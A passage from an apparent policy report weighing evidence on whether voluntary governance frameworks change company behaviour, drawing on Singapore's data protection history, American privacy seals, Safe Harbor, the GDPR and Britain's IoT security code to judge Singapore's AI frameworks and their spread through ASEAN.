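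Financial supervision may influence developers most effectively through their customers. Because MAS holds banks accountable for the AI they buy, a bank has a reason to demand test results, audit rights and notice of changes from its supplier. If enough banks ask for the same things, a developer may find it cheaper to provide them to everyone. But the 2024 review found suppliers withholding information even from banks, and a small bank that rents the same model as thousands of other customers has little power to insist.

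## Evidence from voluntary codes in data protection

From 2002, Singapore asked companies to follow a voluntary code on personal data, and in 2012 it passed a data protection law. The United States also let websites regulate themselves in the late 1990s. Unlike banks, online shops had no supervisor reading their records, but anyone could check whether a site had a privacy policy or displayed a privacy seal.

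### The Model Code and the TrustSg seal

In March 2001 the National Trust Council, an industry-led body with government support, launched TrustSg, a seal for online shops with good business practices. The council accredited organizations, such as the Consumers Association of Singapore, to assess the shops. A fund paid up to half of a company's certification fee, capped at $800 for shops selling to consumers, according to IMDA's *TrustSg programme launched to create a trusted EC environment* (2001).

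In February 2002, a government advisory committee released the Model Data Protection Code for the Private Sector. Its 11 principles asked companies to obtain consent, collect only the data they needed, keep it accurate and secure, and let people see their own records. A principle on sending data abroad was optional. The committee opposed tighter internet regulation and hoped industry would adopt the code widely. It also expected the code to make any later data protection regime easier to set up, according to IMDA (2002). The National Trust Council then included the code in the standards for its seal.

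Few companies joined the accreditation schemes. In 2004, the Consumers Association's scheme, CaseTrust, had about a hundred members, and only a small fraction of Singapore's companies had sought accreditation (Lehdonvirta, *European Union Data Protection Directive*, 2004). The largest provider of the seal, CommerceNet Singapore, had about 340 members in 2009. Companies could also follow the code without a seal, but nobody seems to have counted those that did. The law firm Hunton reported only that "some businesses" adhered to the code (*Singapore Information Ministry Solicits Comments on Proposed Data Privacy Framework*).

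Lehdonvirta also tried to find out what the seal required. CommerceNet emailed its code on request, which was the Model Code. CaseTrust did not reply, and it showed companies its full criteria only after they paid a S$120 application fee. A customer with a complaint could pay for mediation, but the mediator could not impose a decision. The worst a company risked was losing the seal, unless the customer also had a legal claim.

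The consultancy Galexia checked the first 168 companies on CommerceNet's list in early 2009. Galexia's *Privacy White Lists* (2009) reports these problems:

| Problem | Share of the 168 companies |
|---|---|
| No working seal on the company's website | 45% |
| No privacy policy available | 26% |
| Membership expired | 14% |
| At least one of these | 54% |

The 54% makes the scheme look worse for privacy than it was, because a company that forgets to display its seal has not misused anyone's data. It matters more that about 44 of these companies had no privacy policy available, although openness was one of the code's principles. CommerceNet had also stopped updating the expiry dates on its list. By mid-April every member was listed as expired, so customers could not use the list to tell current members from former ones.

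### Whether weak uptake or trade led to the 2012 Act

A committee from several ministries began reviewing data protection in 2005. The government announced in February 2011 that it would legislate, and Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in October 2012. Most of its duties took effect in July 2014.

*Consultation Paper on Proposed Consumer DP Regime*, from Singapore's information ministry (MICA), argued that people needed protection against misuse of their personal data because it had become more valuable and easier to collect. It also argued that a data protection law would put Singapore on a par with other advanced economies and strengthen its position as "a trusted hub for businesses."

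In a 2012 speech quoted by Pinsent Masons (2012), the minister, Yaacob Ibrahim, said that "nothing prevents organisations from freely collecting, using, sharing or selling" people's data without consent. The code had recommended against this for ten years, so he evidently did not consider it much of a constraint.

Siew (2011), a Singaporean technology journalist, was blunter in *Singapore considers "do-not-call" list in overdue data protection law*, writing of telemarketing that "when there's no penalty, there's no willingness to comply." Guidance alone is unlikely to stop unwanted calls and texts, because the sender profits while other people put up with the nuisance. But they are weaker evidence against the Model Code, whose drafters do not appear to have considered a do-not-call list.

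The legal scholar Simon Chesterman concluded in *After Privacy* (2012) that Singapore adopted its data protection law mainly for economic reasons. He argued that most countries adopt such laws to slow the flow of data, but Singapore wanted to increase it by persuading foreign companies that their data would be safe there. He also cautioned against assuming that Singapore drafted the law to pass the EU's test for adequate protection.

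Singapore most likely legislated for the sake of trade, and because too few companies had joined the voluntary code for it to serve that purpose. Trade alone doesn't explain the timing, since the committee had already warned in its 2002 report that Singapore might be at a competitive disadvantage without a data protection regime, and had called the code a "first step" towards possible legislation. By 2012, Malaysia, India, Vietnam and the Philippines had data protection rules of their own, and the code still didn't cover enough companies. A European business sending data to Singapore needs to know that the particular company receiving it will protect it, which a scheme with a few hundred members usually can't guarantee.

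Much of the code reappears in the Act, including the principles on consent, accuracy and security. But the code was adapted from a Canadian code based on OECD guidelines from 1980, and the Act could have been based directly on the same sources, so the overlap does not prove that the code shaped the law.

The Act's main addition was enforcement. A new regulator, the PDPC, could order a company to stop using data, or to pay up to S$1 million, and people harmed by a violation could sue, according to Hunton (2012). The Act also created a Do Not Call registry, with fines of up to S$10,000. People had registered more than 600,000 numbers by the time IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the new law. That figure indicates demand for the registry but doesn't measure any drop in calls.

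Rosemary Lee of the law firm Pinsent Masons expected Singapore's data protection Act to affect multinationals less than small firms, because many multinationals already met European standards. If Lee was right, foreign law had led these companies to adopt many of the practices in Singapore's voluntary code.

### A voluntary mark that rests on a law

Singapore introduced another voluntary seal, the Data Protection Trustmark, in 2019. An independent assessor examines a company's data protection policies and practices before it can use the mark. Unlike TrustSg, the mark operates alongside a data protection law. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they apply for the mark, so the PDPC can punish a certified company for misusing data even if the assessor missed the problem.

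IMDA has promoted the mark as a competitive advantage. Tan Kiat How, then its chief executive, told OnScreen Asia during the pilot that companies could now "visibly communicate" how sound their policies were. Evidence that certified companies handle data better is harder to find. In IMDA's *DPTM success stories* (2020), the head of the insurer AIG Singapore calls data protection an ongoing process and says it "is not about ticking the boxes." Like the quotes from AI Verify's users, this is a testimonial from a company that chose to take part.

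A better test is possible because the PDPC publishes many of its decisions against companies by name. Researchers could compare how often certified and uncertified companies of similar size and industry appear in them, before and after certification.

### Privacy notices in the shadow of a law

The best early figures on self-regulation come from American surveys of websites. Georgetown University ran the 1999 survey, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ran the others. The FTC judged sites by four principles: notice (telling people what data the site collects), choice (letting them refuse some uses of it), access (letting them see and correct it), and security (protecting it).

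| Survey and sample | Sites with any privacy disclosure | Data-collecting sites that met all four principles, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, 674 American commercial sites | 14% | Not measured |
| 1999, 361 busy sites | 66% | About 10% |
| 2000, 335 busy sites | 88% | 20% |
| 2000, 91 of the 100 busiest sites | 100% | 42% |

The jump from 14% to 66% exaggerates the change, because the 1998 sample included many small sites and the next one did not. Among the most popular sites, the share with a disclosure still rose from 71% in 1998 to 100% in 2000.

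In July 1998 the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that new legislation would be appropriate if industry did not have effective self-regulation by the end of the year. A group of large companies had just formed the Online Privacy Alliance to promote privacy policies. In 1999 IBM, a major web advertiser, said it would stop advertising on sites without privacy policies. The threat of regulation therefore probably influenced websites partly through their business partners, although some websites may have been responding to customers who worried about privacy.

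In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two that self-regulation had not gone far enough, and asked Congress for a law. Congress did not pass one, and in October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request. If websites had acted only because of the threat of legislation, their practices should then have worsened.

A survey that December found no sign of this. *Privacy Online* (Adkinson, Eisenach and Lenard, 2002), from the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank, repeated the FTC's 2000 survey and found that the share of the busiest sites collecting personal information had fallen from 96% to 84%. The share with third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between sites, had fallen from 78% to 48%. But two months is too short for habits to decay, and the collapse in online advertising that year could explain much of the drop in cookies.

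These surveys mostly measured written policy. The researchers read each site's disclosures but did not check, for example, whether people who asked to see their data received it. The 20% of sites that met all four principles had therefore promised to do something about each one, but it is unknown how many kept their promises.

Published privacy promises had legal force because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 1998 it brought a case against GeoCities, a web hosting company, for misrepresenting how it used members' data. A site that published nothing faced much less risk of such a case. Companies that had made specific promises were the most exposed, which gave their lawyers a reason to keep privacy policies vague.

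### How a seal can attract worse websites

TRUSTe sold the best-known American privacy seal. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006, compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million popular ones. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software checked for spyware and spam by downloading programs from websites and signing up for their emails. By those ratings, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified ones.

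Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people or firms it would be better to exclude. Suppose a seal costs any online shop 30. A famous shop that customers already trust would gain only 20 in extra sales from the seal, while an obscure shop with dubious practices would gain 100. If the certifier checks carefully, the dubious shop fails. If it hardly checks, the dubious shop buys the seal and the famous one does not. Customers may therefore do better to treat a lax seal as a warning.

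Sites that offer downloads and sign-ups have more opportunities to misbehave, and may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore compared only complex commercial sites, and the certified ones were still less trustworthy. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a smaller and stricter program, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

In TRUSTe's partial defense, it certified privacy practices, not general good behavior. A site could follow its privacy policy and still send a lot of spam that the policy allowed, though few customers who saw the seal would have known this. Nearly 95% of certified sites were trustworthy. Edelman's result concerns which sites the seal attracted and does not show that getting the seal made any site worse.

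TRUSTe's checking had serious gaps. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped annual rechecks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it did them every year.

### The Safe Harbor list

Safe Harbor was a voluntary scheme for American companies, created in response to European law. From October 1998, a European directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection, according to the American government's *Safe Harbor Overview*. Under an agreement reached in 2000, an American company could receive European data if it certified to the Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles, and it could assess its own compliance.

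About 450 companies had joined by May 2004, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Osborne Clarke's *More US converts to Safe Harbor* (2004). In October 2008 the department claimed nearly 1,700. Galexia downloaded the official list that month and worked through it, as Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) reports:

| Stage of the count | Organizations left |
|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 1,597 |
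| After removing duplicates, a test file and organizations that held no European data | 1,571 |
| After removing those the department itself marked "not current" | 1,242 |
| Current members, after removing others that had not renewed | 1,109 |
| Met the most basic requirements | 348 |
| Met them and covered all categories of data | 54 |

Only 31% of current members met the basic requirements, and many of the others had no public privacy policy. Galexia tested only a few of the scheme's principles, so probably even fewer companies complied with all of them. Some of the 54 may have had little data to protect, and a company outside the 54 might have had a good reason to cover only some of its data, such as employee records. But a European customer who relied on the official total would have badly overestimated the protection the scheme offered.

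The FTC was slow to pursue false claims and could penalize them only lightly. It brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. That October it settled with six companies that still claimed certification after letting it lapse, and in early 2014 with about a dozen more. Most of these companies only had to promise not to make such claims again. The World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* (2010) accused the department of "indifference and neglect" in its subtitle. With little chance of a serious penalty, a company had little reason to renew on time or fix its policy.

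The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 mainly because of American government surveillance, so the ruling does not establish whether the companies had kept their promises.

### Few takers for a stricter scheme

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum started a stricter scheme, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, in 2011. Before a company can join, an approved outside body must check its practices. In Singapore, each requirement also has legal backing. The Global CBPR Forum's *SG Global CBPR Enforcement Mapping* matches the scheme's assessment questions to sections of the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 that the regulator can enforce.

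Ten years after the Asia-Pacific certificate was launched, only a few dozen companies held it, far fewer than had joined Safe Harbor. Outside checking costs more than self-certification, but the two schemes also offered different benefits. Safe Harbor gave companies legal access to European data, whereas for years the Asia-Pacific certificate had little legal effect in most participating countries. Singapore did not accept it as a basis for sending data abroad until 2020.

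A government that wants a trustworthy voluntary mark can use strict checks to keep careless companies out, but without a substantial reward, those checks also leave the mark with too few members to change an industry. Safe Harbor would have looked like the much more successful of the two schemes if judged by its number of members.

### What binding law changed, and what it cost

These failures do not show that a law would have worked. The largest test is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

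Decoupling occurs even where the law is binding, because websites can post notices without honoring visitors' choices. Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed more than 6,000 websites popular in the EU. The share with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5% by the time the law took effect, and 62.1% then had a cookie notice. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) tested the notices on 560 European websites in depth and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. Some sites recorded that a visitor had agreed to tracking before the visitor had chosen anything, and a few did so after the visitor had refused.

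*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology firms, such as advertisers and analytics companies, were present on more than 27,000 websites. The average number per site fell by about 15% in the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect but had recovered by the end of 2018. The temporary decline favored the largest suppliers, especially Google, because websites tended to drop the smaller ones.

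The law had a longer effect on how much data companies kept. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a cloud computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than they otherwise would have. This is strong evidence of changed practice because the records measure the companies' actual computer use rather than their stated policies. It is less clear how much of the deleted data had put anyone at risk.

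The harms were also large. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left probably had few users or poor privacy practices. But developers usually can't tell which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches probably also meant that some useful apps never appeared.

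Few studies measure whether any privacy rule reduced harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) is an exception. It compares American states that had passed laws requiring companies to tell customers when their data has leaked with states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced identity theft from such leaks by an estimated 6.1% on average.

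There appears to be no comparable study of Singapore's Act. The PDPC does use its powers, and in 2019 it fined the health group SingHealth and its technology provider a total of S$1 million after hackers stole the records of about 1.5 million patients. But slides from a Privacy Laws & Business conference describe the regulator as part of the government rather than an independent authority, and the law as "minimalist". A finding about the GDPR may not apply to Singapore's Act, which has narrower duties and much lower maximum fines.

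### Chatbot cards and AI badges

Singapore's chatbot information card resembles the American privacy notices of the 1990s in that it is public, easy to write, and requested but not required by the government. If it follows the same pattern, most well-known deployers will publish a card within a few years, but far fewer will explain their chatbot's limits in useful detail. Counting cards would then overstate the change in behavior, as counting privacy notices did in 2000.

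A false statement on a card could also have legal consequences, because Singapore's consumer protection law covers false and misleading claims. That risk makes the card more credible, but it also gives deployers a reason to be vague, as it did for American websites. IMDA's request for substantive statements should help, but only if someone objects to empty ones, as with Britain's governance code.

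AI Verify awards no seal, so a dubious vendor cannot buy one to reassure customers. If Singapore later created an AI seal, it should expect the vendors with the weakest reputations to want it most. The Trustmark is a better model than TrustSg because it combines an outside assessment with a law that applies to everyone. An AI seal would have only the assessment, unless an existing law covered the system.

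Accreditation for AI testers lasts 12 months, so the public list of accredited firms will soon be misleading if nobody maintains it, as happened with the CommerceNet and Safe Harbor lists. The AI Verify Foundation could avoid this by publishing the date each firm's accreditation expires and removing firms that do not renew.

Researchers could also borrow the methods of the privacy studies. Matte and colleagues did not need the websites' cooperation to check whether a cookie banner respected a refusal. A researcher could likewise ask a public chatbot a few hundred questions and compare its behavior with its model card. This would not work for systems that outsiders cannot use, such as a bank's internal credit model.

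## Whether Singapore's approach has spread to other governments

A framework that changed little in Singapore could still change how companies behave elsewhere if other governments adopted it. But similar rules in two countries don't prove that one government copied the other, because both may have drawn on the same source. For AI, that source is often the OECD's principles of May 2019, which call for transparency and accountability and have been endorsed by dozens of governments.

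The best evidence that another government borrowed from Singapore is distinctive wording or structure that both texts share but their common source lacks, especially if the dates fit and records show who drafted the later text. Similarly, a mistake shared by two students is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, which they could have reached independently.

### The ASEAN guides

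The clearest sign that Singapore's approach may have spread is the voluntary *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024). Digital ministers from the ten states then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed it at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024.

ASEAN's guidance recommends measures in the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework, in the same order and with the same definitions. Both documents also contain the same grammatical error in the phrase "aid organisations in setting its risk appetite." The OECD's principles contain neither the four areas nor that phrase, so they cannot explain the match. The law firm Linklaters also found, in *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance*, that the two frameworks have the same core components.

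| | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Four | The same four |
| Human involvement | In, over or out of the loop, depending on the probability and severity of harm | The same, plus three named levels of risk |
| Principles | Two | Seven |
| Intended users | Companies that deploy AI at scale | Developers, deployers and governments |
| Effects on jobs | Left out | Companies should assess them |
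| Self-assessment | A separate guide, ISAGO | An annex adapted from ISAGO |
| Advice to governments | None | Five national and three regional recommendations |

ASEAN's terms for human involvement also appear to come from Singapore. Singapore and ASEAN both use "over the loop" and "out of the loop", while the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which ASEAN's drafters consulted, use "on the loop" and "in command".

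ASEAN's seven principles are much weaker evidence of Singapore's influence. One of them, "privacy and data governance", has the same name as a requirement in the EU guidelines, and ASEAN also lists OECD and UNESCO texts among its references. Singapore had borrowed its principles too. PDPC wrote that its framework converted existing, common ethical principles into practices. Singapore's own contribution was mostly those practices, which ASEAN copied.

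ASEAN's most relevant change to developer behavior was to address developers directly. ASEAN asks them to tell deployers about a system's limitations and risks, and suggests that deployers write such duties into their contracts. It also encourages companies to consider how AI will affect their employees' jobs, which PDPC had left for separate study, but still refers readers to a Singaporean guide on redesigning jobs.

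IMDA led the development of the 2024 guide, according to its *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, and it chairs the group that wrote the 2025 supplement on generative AI. The overlapping text therefore very likely came from Singapore. But IMDA's leading role weakens the case that other governments chose Singapore's model, because the overlap shows only that the other members accepted IMDA's text. Endorsing a voluntary guide requires little of a government, much as signing a code requires little of a company.

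ASEAN's supplement on generative AI also follows Singapore's framework. Singapore released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) on May 30 of that year. Less than eight months later, ASEAN (2025) published the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, which has the same nine dimensions in the same order, from accountability to AI for the public good. ASEAN wrote the supplement for policymakers, so most companies would notice it only if their own government acted on it.

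### Whether companies in the region changed

There is no good evidence that any company in Southeast Asia changed its practice because of the guides. ASEAN's 2024 guide uses six organizations as examples, including Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments group, and Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate. Gojek tests its models against fixed benchmarks before deploying them, and an Aboitiz management committee must vet all AI decisions. These practices were already in place when ASEAN wrote about them, so the guide cannot have caused them.

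Three of the six examples come from Singapore. They are two government bodies and UCARE.AI, a company whose software predicts hospital bills and which Singapore had already featured in its own compendium of examples. The supplement's four examples are a Vietnamese language model, a Thai one, an internal program at the consulting firm Accenture, and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is a testing toolkit rather than a company that changed how it works.

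ASEAN also proposed a regional compendium of organizations whose practices fit the guide. It expected that featured companies could promote themselves as responsible and that others would follow their example. As a signaling scheme, the compendium would have the usual selection problem. ASEAN acknowledged that a central AI ethics board may be too onerous for smaller companies.

A researcher could test the guide's effect on developers by checking whether contracts follow its advice. If the guide had an effect, contracts signed after February 2024 should require developers to disclose training data and known limitations more often than earlier contracts did, and the increase should be larger in Southeast Asia than in comparable markets elsewhere. Nobody appears to have collected such contracts.

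### Vietnam's binding law

Vietnam endorsed the guide in February 2024. In December 2025 its National Assembly passed a general AI law, the first in Southeast Asia, which took effect on March 1, 2026. The law imposes duties on developers and deployers, including foreign companies that serve Vietnam.

Vietnam's law and ASEAN's guide both use three levels of risk, but this is weak evidence that the law drew on the guide, because the levels mean different things. ASEAN bases them on the probability and severity of harm. Vietnam's middle level is for systems that could mislead people who don't realize that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content, which is closer to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Vietnam's requirement that high-risk systems undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the legal requirements, is also closer to the EU's Act.

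Vietnam broke no promise to its neighbors, because ASEAN had made clear that its guide would not replace existing or future laws. The case shows that a government can endorse the voluntary approach and still want penalties at home. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* had described the guide's light touch as more pragmatic than the EU's stricter approach. That description of the guide was fair, but Vietnam later took a stricter approach of its own.

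Singapore's approach may work less well in other countries because, according to Allen and colleagues, Singapore can legislate quickly if voluntary measures fail, whereas lawmaking elsewhere may be slower and more contested. Companies in Singapore therefore follow the framework under a credible threat of regulation. A government that copied only the text would not have that threat, and might reasonably decide that it needed a law instead. Allen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in economies of a different size and with a different regulatory culture.

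### What a mapping does for a company

Singapore has also tried to make its tools fit other countries' frameworks. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk, a table that matches the items in AI Verify with those in NIST's framework. IMDA later added one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI.

The imaginary lender's fairness check shows how this can save work. Under a similar item in NIST's framework, Measure 2.11, organizations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The lender can use its manual page on the choice of metric and its error rates for the two groups as evidence for both frameworks.

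The two items only partly match. NIST's item covers the biases the organization identified earlier, and NIST includes human and institutional biases as well as statistical ones. So the lender might also have to check whether its loan officers trust the model too readily, which a comparison of error rates would not reveal. The ISO standard is broader still, because it requires internal audits and regular management reviews, which a company could lack even if its model did well on every AI Verify test.

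According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the mappings were meant to help businesses offer AI products in several markets and to make Singapore a hub for testing. Companies might adopt a second framework they would otherwise have skipped because a mapping makes it less work to follow, or the mapping might only save time for companies that already planned to follow both. No published figures show how many companies use the mappings or how much work they save.

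A mapping also doesn't oblige anyone to accept the result. Under mutual recognition, an authority in one country treats a certificate or label from another as proof that a product meets its own requirements. Neither AI Verify nor NIST's framework produces a certificate, so an authority has nothing to recognize. A company can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but only by passing a certifier's audit. A mapping helps the company prepare for that audit but doesn't guarantee that it will pass.

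### Device labels that other countries accept

Singapore has achieved mutual recognition for another technology, connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Its Cyber Security Agency introduced security labels for these devices in October 2020. The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but Wi-Fi routers must have a label. The lowest of its four levels covers basic protections, such as unique default passwords and software updates, and the highest requires a laboratory to try to break into the device.

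Finland agreed to recognize Singapore's labels in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. Under these agreements, Singapore treats a Finnish label as meeting its third level, but a German one as meeting only its second. A manufacturer whose camera has a suitable Singaporean label can get a Finnish, German or South Korean label without repeating the tests. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to meet the Singaporean label's requirements.

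This does not count as the spread of Singapore's model, because Finland introduced its label in 2019, before Singapore did. Singapore, Finland and Germany all drew on the same European standard for connected devices, which makes it harder to show that one government influenced another. The shared standard also makes recognition much easier, because each authority knows what the other's label means.

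AI Verify lets companies set their own thresholds, so a foreign regulator that received a completed report would know which tests a company ran but not whether its system met any particular standard. The new accreditation program could give foreign regulators a reason to trust Singapore's testers, but governments would still have to agree on what counts as a pass, perhaps for one use at a time, such as medical summaries or credit scoring.

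### Taking the chatbot card to ASEAN

Singapore is now trying to spread a simpler tool. Josephine Teo, the country's digital minister, discussed an idea similar to the chatbot information card at a summit in Jakarta in June 2026, a month before the card came out. *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps* (Goh, 2026) describes a voluntary rollout combined with engagement with ASEAN. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 (The Star, *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption*, 2026), and Teo said it would seek to align the region's approaches to AI governance (Goh, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, 2026).

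No other ASEAN government appears to have adopted the card yet. Singapore also shares the role of setting the region's AI agenda with Malaysia. Malaysia led the study and consultations behind the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which the region's leaders launched in 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*.

The card could reach other countries without their governments' help. Google and Meta, which intend to use the guidelines as a reference, offer their chatbots across much of the region. Once they have written a card for users in Singapore, they could translate it for users in Indonesia or Thailand with little extra work. Singapore's agencies may also set an example. Xinhua reports that the National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board plan to refer to the guidelines for their public chatbots.

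If another government adopts the card, researchers could use a neighboring country without one as a control. They would need to start the study before the announcement and check whether the same companies had improved their disclosures everywhere.

### Whether the main purpose is influence

Singapore launched its first framework at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2019, and the second edition there a year later. Foreign investors and governments were a more natural audience for these launches than local companies looking for advice on their AI models. This fits the "open for business" message that Allen and colleagues saw in the 2019 launch. They also quote the national AI strategy, which aims to make the country "a credible leader and preferred site for AI development". They attribute Singapore's preference for soft law partly to its attempt to stay balanced between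 the United States and China.

*ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy*, a commentary by the consultancy The Asia Group, said Singapore "showed off its regional leadership" at the 2024 ministers' meeting, which China, the EU, India and the United States also attended. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that Singapore knew it was too small to set the world's AI rules and would probably have to accept rules set by others. Offering tests compatible with every country's rules is a sensible way for a small country to gain influence.

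Skeptics could also point to the role of large technology companies. When the AI Verify Foundation began in 2023, its leading members were IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the AI firm Aicadium. In 2025, the ASEAN working group that IMDA chairs held a seminar with Microsoft and a course for policymakers with Google. These companies benefit from being seen with a trusted government and from tests with no pass mark. However, they also know a lot about testing AI, and their membership does not show that they weakened the tests. Earlier drafts of the tests and the changes each company requested would be better evidence.

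In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*, Singapore's minister called the regional guide "an important signal" to AI developers and policymakers to keep Southeast Asia's needs in mind. Teo added that common guidelines would help developers meet those needs. On this account, the signal is useful because it tells companies what a large group of customers wants. The preferences of a region of more than 600 million people are much harder for a developer to ignore than those of a country of six million.

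Another benefit, according to the legal scholar Jerrold Soh and two co-authors quoted by Allen and colleagues, is that when government and industry write a framework together, regulators learn how the technology works before they have to write binding rules. In *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* (2026), Zac Richardson and Miro Plueckebaum argue that an international agreement to pace AI development would need ways of verifying compliance that all sides trust, and that Singapore is well placed to help create them. That work would require a reputation for neutrality, so building one now could be useful later.

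Singapore's device labels show that an approach can be both influential and useful. The Finnish and German authorities had to rely on the labels to protect their own consumers, which they would have had little reason to do if the labels were only good publicity. No foreign regulator is known to accept an AI Verify report in place of its own checks. Such acceptance would be much better evidence that the tool is useful abroad than another regional document that includes Singapore's four areas.

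## Whether voluntary frameworks turn into law or delay it

The European standard behind Singapore's device labels grew out of a voluntary British code, and Britain has since made parts of that code compulsory. Researchers surveyed manufacturers every year before and after the change, so it is possible to compare progress under the code with progress under the law. Nobody can yet make that comparison for AI.

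### Britain's device code, before and after the law

The *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (2018), from Britain's digital ministry, DCMS, contains 13 guidelines for makers of internet of things (IoT) devices, such as smart speakers and connected baby monitors. One of its three priorities was a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells security researchers how to report a flaw. Companies publish these policies on their websites, so they are easy to count.

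The security consultancy Copper Horse has looked for them every year since 2018, checking several hundred manufacturers around the world. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, give the full series:

| Survey | Manufacturers with a policy | What the British government did that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Published the voluntary code |
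| 2019 | 13.3% | Consulted on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Announced that it would regulate |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Introduced a bill |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Brought the Act into force, without detailed duties |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Set the detailed duties |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Began applying the duties, on April 29 |
| 2025 | 40.5% | Continued to apply them |

From 2018 to 2022 the share rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about 4.4 a year. It dipped in 2023 because the researchers added 121 manufacturers, and over 95% of these had no policy, according to ASHB (2024), a trade association for smart homes and buildings. At most six of the 121 had one, so at least 101 (31%) of the other 325 did. Adoption among those 325 had probably kept rising at about the same pace as before.

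The share then rose by 11.6 points in 2024 and 4.9 in 2025. If it would have kept rising by 4.4 points a year without the law, the law added about 7 points in its first year and about half a point in its second. These estimates could understate the law's effect on the companies it covers, because some manufacturers in the survey may not sell in Britain.

Better evidence comes from the law's requirement that manufacturers also publish when they will acknowledge a report and provide updates. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) found that 97 manufacturers had a policy with such timelines, up from 42 a year earlier. That increase of 55 accounts for almost all of the increase of 56 in manufacturers with any policy. The European standard had recommended the same timelines since 2020 with little success, so the law is the most likely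 reason so many companies added them in 2024.

The researchers also checked the manufacturers of popular devices at large retailers:

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| European Union | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

In the law's first year, the British share rose by 17 points, compared with 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States. The EU and American shares then largely caught up. Manufacturers post the policies they write for British customers on websites that anyone can read, so the law may have raised the figures abroad too. A similar EU law was also approaching, which may have contributed. The researchers changed how they sampled products in 2025, so the American jump of over 30 points may partly reflect the new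 sampling.

Companies also faced pressure while the code was voluntary. The lawyers Kim and Kahmann noted when it came out that the government already wanted to make parts of it enforceable, and the government began consulting on a law seven months later. Some of the early growth may therefore have come from the threat of regulation. A policy on a website is also only limited evidence that a company has changed its practices. Panesar and colleagues found that the kitchen brand Tefal's manuals gave an address for reporting flaws that led to a page that no longer existed.

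### Why Britain gave up on a voluntary approach

DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) noted that over 90% of the manufacturers reviewed in 2018 lacked an adequate disclosure program. The minister wrote that it was "now clear that decisive action is needed". DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021) reported that only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code. The ministry expected few others to do so, because customers could not see how secure a device was, which gave manufacturers little reason to pay for security.

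Pledges were a poor measure of the code's influence. The share of manufacturers with a disclosure policy nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020, though hardly any had made a pledge. But the ministry was right that the large majority still had no policy. If the share had kept rising by 4.4 percentage points a year, it would have taken until around 2039 for all manufacturers to have one.

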